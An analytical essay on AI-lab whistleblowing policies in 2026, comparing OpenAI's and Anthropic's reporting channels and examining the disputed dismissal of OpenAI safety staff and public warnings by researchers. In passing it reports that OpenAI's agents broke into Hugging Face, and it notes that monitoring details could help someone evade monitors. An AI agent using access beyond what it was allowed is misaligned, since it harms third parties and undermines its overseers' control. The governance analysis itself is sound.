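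How OpenAI treats the researcher depends on how Compliance classifies the report. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an AI safety concern, but it classifies an intentional breach of a policy on AI testing as misconduct. The researcher may know that nobody ran the test but not whether someone skipped it on purpose. Finding out would normally take an investigation, yet the researcher gets a formal one only if the report already counts as misconduct. If SB 53 required OpenAI to run the test, however, skipping it also broke the law, which the policy treats as misconduct whatever the motive.

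If the report counts as misconduct, an investigation team establishes the facts and a manager helps decide the outcome. The researcher should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. If the report counts as a safety concern, Compliance and the experts it consults decide whether to take it further, and the researcher is notified when they have finished.

The case is harder if the person who approved the release is a senior executive. On the misconduct track, OpenAI checks for conflicts before it assigns an investigator, but the policy does not explain who the "appropriate manager" is if the accused is at the top of the company. The policy mentions no conflict check on the safety track. Compliance could take the concern to the SSC, but the researcher has no right to require this. Their remaining option under the policy is to go to the authorities.

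SB 53 also entitles a researcher at either company to monthly updates if the researcher is a covered employee and the law covers the report, whether or not the company's policy mentions these updates.

### AIWI's assessments

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside specialists, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who leads work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven priority weaknesses in that text:

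- The Legal team controlled the system.
- There was no sign of independent oversight.
- OpenAI published nothing on how well the system worked.
- It made no firm promise of feedback to reporters.
- Employees probably could not enforce the protections, because standard at-will terms would override them.
- The rules on what to report, and to whom, were confusing.
- The policy did not explain who could learn a reporter's identity.

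AIWI found that the January 2026 policy wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the central role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. AIWI had sent OpenAI its findings before the revision, but OpenAI said it was already rewriting the text, so it is unclear how much the findings influenced the revision.

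AIWI was probably too generous about the deadlines. It counts them among the three critical improvements without noting that they apply only to reports of misconduct. For warnings of danger from a model, the reports AIWI cares most about, OpenAI has barely met that recommendation.

AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53 and found no commitment to the monthly updates, quarterly summaries and annual notices that the law requires, and no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that these omissions do not show that OpenAI is breaking the law, because the company may do all of this without writing it into the policy. But an employee who relies on the policy would not know what to expect.

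OpenAI lets all staff use its anonymous line, which AIWI saw as a possible advantage over the law. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company may regard everyone as a "covered employee" under SB 53, but access to a company hotline does not give someone that legal status.

The policy still has the older problems of enforceability and independence. It does not establish that its promises bind OpenAI beyond what statutes already require, and it offers no appeal. AIWI also warns that OpenAI could invoke attorney-client privilege to withhold discussions of a report in a later retaliation case. AIWI advises staff with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who have reported only within their company. An employee with a securities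 complaint who follows OpenAI's advice to use internal channels could lose that protection if they report nowhere else.

AIWI's view of Anthropic's policy is more tentative. AIWI credited Anthropic with publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, and with being the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring its system through internal and external reviews. It hoped this would lead to published figures, and so to Level 2 transparency. The July RSP partly supports this commitment by providing for regular internal reviews and a roughly annual third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

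AIWI did not know how the RSP policy fits with Anthropic's unpublished policies, or exactly which outside partners that policy covers. It also could not identify the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that internal reports of RSP breaches are legally protected from retaliation. The legal basis matters if the RSP is voluntary, because an employee dismissed over such a report would need to show a court which law or contract the company had broken.

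AIWI promised a full evaluation of both policies but has apparently not yet published one. The Future of Life Institute's scores are a partial substitute. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic 4.7 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8 and Google 4.9 in November 2025, before either new policy appeared. By June 2026, Anthropic's score had risen by 1.0 points, OpenAI's by 0.6 and Google's by 0.7. Google had not published a policy, so the new policies may explain only part of the other two companies' gains.

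### The two policies compared

The Information reported on OpenAI's revision under the headline "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic". OpenAI's policy is broader and more detailed, but Anthropic gives its board a more certain role and does more to protect public criticism. Anthropic's RSP rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that such terms exist. The table compares OpenAI's January 2026 policy with Anthropic's channel and the July 2026 RSP, then compares both companies' policies with the four principles of the Right to Warn letter.

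| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | RSP breaches only | Misconduct and AI safety concerns |
| Recipient | RSO or another executive; also a board member if the RSO is accused | Several teams for misconduct; Compliance for safety concerns |
| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline | Integrity Line, with anonymous two-way contact |
| Timelines | "Promptly", with no dates | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns |
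| Board role | Quarterly updates on all reports | Audit Committee or SSC, at the company's discretion |
| Appeal | None in the RSP | None |
| External reporting | Not addressed in the RSP; the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks on this in 2025 | Any authorised government body, without notice to OpenAI |
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | Mostly met, but no mention of equity | Not in the policy; OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in 2024 |
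| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met | Partly met |
| 3. Freedom to raise concerns with the public and others | Partly met, through the limit on non-disparagement terms | Partly met, for government bodies |
| 4. No retaliation for going public if other routes fail | No counterpart in the RSP | No counterpart outside the EU appendix |

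## 2026: dismissals and public warnings put the policies to the test

In 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch. Later that year it dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had helped investigate one of the company's worst incidents. OpenAI cited misconduct in all four cases, and all four people disputed it. At Anthropic, a researcher resigned to warn the public about AI development as a whole, a problem that whistleblowing policies do not normally handle.

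### The executive who opposed a launch

OpenAI dismissed the executive in January, the same month it published its revised policy. Sayidali and colleagues write that weeks earlier she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The product was AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO, a radio station summarising a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

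Outsiders can rarely tell whether a dismissal like this is retaliation. Suspicious timing is weak evidence, because a safety executive probably objects to something most months, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated people accused of similar conduct who had not opposed a launch. That information is in personnel files, which companies have good reason to keep private and which usually become public only in a lawsuit, if at all.

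Both accounts can be partly true. A company may have looked for a real breach, or punished it more harshly, because the employee had become a nuisance. AIWI's proposed figures on how many people leave after raising concerns could show whether they leave more often than their colleagues, though the figures would not resolve any single case. Sayidali and colleagues argue that without such evidence, the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to the remaining staff.

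### The October dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

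The three responded on 8 October with a four-page open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the letter's addressees as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Compliance may escalate safety concerns to the first two.

In the letter, the three denied dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs or leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject on 1 September. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, and protect open discussion. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals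 to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, also on X, said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

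Wang, whose case did not involve an outside evaluator, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. She also said she had opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes (Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

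OpenAI replied on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave few further details. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

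The statement to NPR suggests that work with the evaluator was at least part of the reason for the dismissals. This fits what Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI had told them. But Forlini reports that when OpenAI answered Fortune's questions, it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed.

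### What OpenAI's policy settles

OpenAI's January policy allows staff to report to government agencies and legislators, but it does not list outside evaluators among the authorities. METR is a nonprofit, so an employee who gives it information without permission cannot rely on that protection. OpenAI also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and "improper system access" as misconduct, which closely match the reasons the three say they were given.

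But the policy does not settle whether anything Korbak told METR was unauthorised. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and had made him its technical contact, so it must have authorised some disclosure. Suppose OpenAI had approved sharing a set of logs with METR, and an evaluator then asked how the monitoring system behind them worked. An employee in Korbak's position could reasonably see answering as part of the job, while the company could reasonably object that nobody had approved it. Outsiders would need to see his instructions and what he told METR to judge who was right.

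Even a proven breach would not rule out retaliation, because the policy defines retaliation by the reason for the punishment. The policy also bans punishing people for "participating in an investigation", and Korbak and Balesni had taken part in one about the Hugging Face incident. However, the policy mainly describes investigations of reported misconduct, so it is unclear whether this clause would cover a technical inquiry.

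There is no public evidence that any of the three used the Integrity Line or took a concern to Compliance. Even if none of them did, the policy might still protect them, because OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions. Balesni says he worked with senior executives and the board on a commitment among AI companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, so leadership probably knew his views. A formal report would still have helped by creating a dated record of what he raised and who received it.

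The policy offers less to people accused of misconduct. OpenAI commits to treating both "complainants and subjects" fairly, and its investigators interview those involved. It does not promise the accused written reasons or a chance to challenge the findings. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him without identifying any improper conversation, which may still have been consistent with its policy.

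The case resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. Zvi reports that the official reason was that Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming memo with outside researchers six months earlier. Cases like these could arise if a company used confidentiality rules to remove critics. They could also arise if the company enforced the rules fairly, because safety researchers work with outsiders more than most staff do and so may break such rules more often.

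### Self-policing and the case for confidentiality

Scorah, Koch and Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argue that the dismissals show why the public cannot rely on AI companies to police themselves. On 12 September Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". About two weeks later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Scorah, Koch and Turner say OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after Brockman signed.

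More broadly, they complain that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants to. They write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, likewise concludes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That slightly overstates the labs' control, since Hugging Face and outside investigators revealed these two incidents. But outsiders are much less likely to discover a problem that stays inside a lab, such as a skipped test or a monitoring failure, unless an employee tells them.

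OpenAI's record of late disclosure is good reason not to rely on its word. It is weaker evidence that the October dismissals were retaliation, since a company can be slow to admit incidents and still dismiss someone for a genuine breach. The argument also depends mainly on the former employees' accounts of what OpenAI told them, and Koch has a stake in it because he leads AIWI's campaign.

There is a reasonable case for strict confidentiality. Details of a lab's monitoring could help someone evade it, and training details could help a less careful competitor. Outside evaluation also depends on the company's trust. If each employee decided what an evaluator should see, companies might admit fewer evaluators or keep safety staff away from sensitive work, as Joshua Achiam warned in 2024. OpenAI made a similar point about the three when it said its work required "a high degree of trust".

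Resolving concerns internally also has advantages. Colleagues who know the system can often fix a fault faster than a regulator could understand it, and an evaluator may misjudge a technical disagreement after hearing only one side. The January policy warns staff that some safety concerns will remain good-faith disagreements and that not everyone will be satisfied with the outcome.

These arguments justify confidentiality rules but not vague accusations. OpenAI could have told each person in writing which disclosure broke which rule without revealing anything to the public. Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. Privacy is also a weak objection, because the three had already published the reasons they say they received.

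If a company gave each evaluator's contact a written list of what they could share and someone to ask about borderline cases, these clearer instructions would help the company prove a real breach and help protect the contact from a false accusation if a dispute arose.

### Warnings about AI development as a whole

Researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after only four months to warn the public, giving up his equity, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His complaint was about this danger rather than a skipped test or a broken promise. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

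No channel for reporting noncompliance could have done much to address this objection, because Anthropic can fully comply with its RSP while building systems that Coxon thinks nobody should build. If he had used the RSP channel anyway, the board would probably have seen his report in a quarterly update as an unsubstantiated claim.

OpenAI's wider definition of an AI safety concern would have covered the objection, but the result might have been much the same. Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and would almost certainly have concluded that they had, because the company's leaders openly discuss catastrophic risk. Coxon would not have been revealing a hidden danger at Anthropic either, since the company itself warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing, according to a headline in The Straits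 Times.

Someone in Coxon's position needs to be able to criticise a company without a financial or legal penalty. Anthropic's ban on non-disparagement terms that stop people from raising safety concerns therefore helps more than its reporting channel. People who leave a company usually forfeit unvested shares, so the loss of his equity does not show that Anthropic punished him. OpenAI's 2024 exit terms, by contrast, had threatened vested shares.

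Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, former colleagues of Coxon, publicly agreed with him while still employed at Anthropic. Both wrote under their own names that AI could cause human extinction. This suggests that at least some staff there feel able to speak about the general danger. It is weaker evidence about junior employees, because Hubinger leads the company's alignment work, and about anyone who wants to disclose a specific fault, because neither post depended on revealing a secret.

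Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October at the invitation of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. Menin has sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies part of any fines or penalties recovered. The bill could encourage people to report broken rules, but it would offer nothing to someone who complains that the rules allow too much.

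By November, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and pointed to delays in training a recent model while the company improved security.

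It is unclear whether these people had tried internal channels first. They may distrust the channels, or may have used them and lost the argument. Many of their fears are about whether to train or release models at all, and a reporting system cannot make leaders change their minds about that, even if it ensures they hear the disagreement. Talking to a reporter is also risky at OpenAI, whose policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

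### Embedded evaluators as a reporting route

Shortly after the dismissals, both companies gave outside evaluators a larger role. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

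The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI might end its work with METR, but it therefore did not. The agreements could also make it easier for staff to raise a problem, because an evaluator inside the company can check a claim against internal evidence and may understand it better than a regulator would. An embedded evaluator closely resembles the independent expert organisation that the Right to Warn signatories wanted staff to be able to approach.

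But the announced terms cover what evaluators may see and publish, not protection for an employee who brings them a concern. OpenAI's January policy does not protect reports to evaluators the way it protects reports to government. An employee who tells METR about a problem outside METR's agreed scope could face the same accusation as Korbak. Anthropic's RSP channel does not include METR as a recipient of reports either.

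Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but American bank examiners work for the government. If METR's staff did too, OpenAI's policy would already protect employees who reported to them. The companies could provide similar protection by explicitly allowing employees to report safety concerns to embedded evaluators, including concerns outside the agreed scope, and by extending their bans on retaliation to those reports. Evaluators may also need protection, because they depend on the lab for access and Grassley's bill may not cover them.
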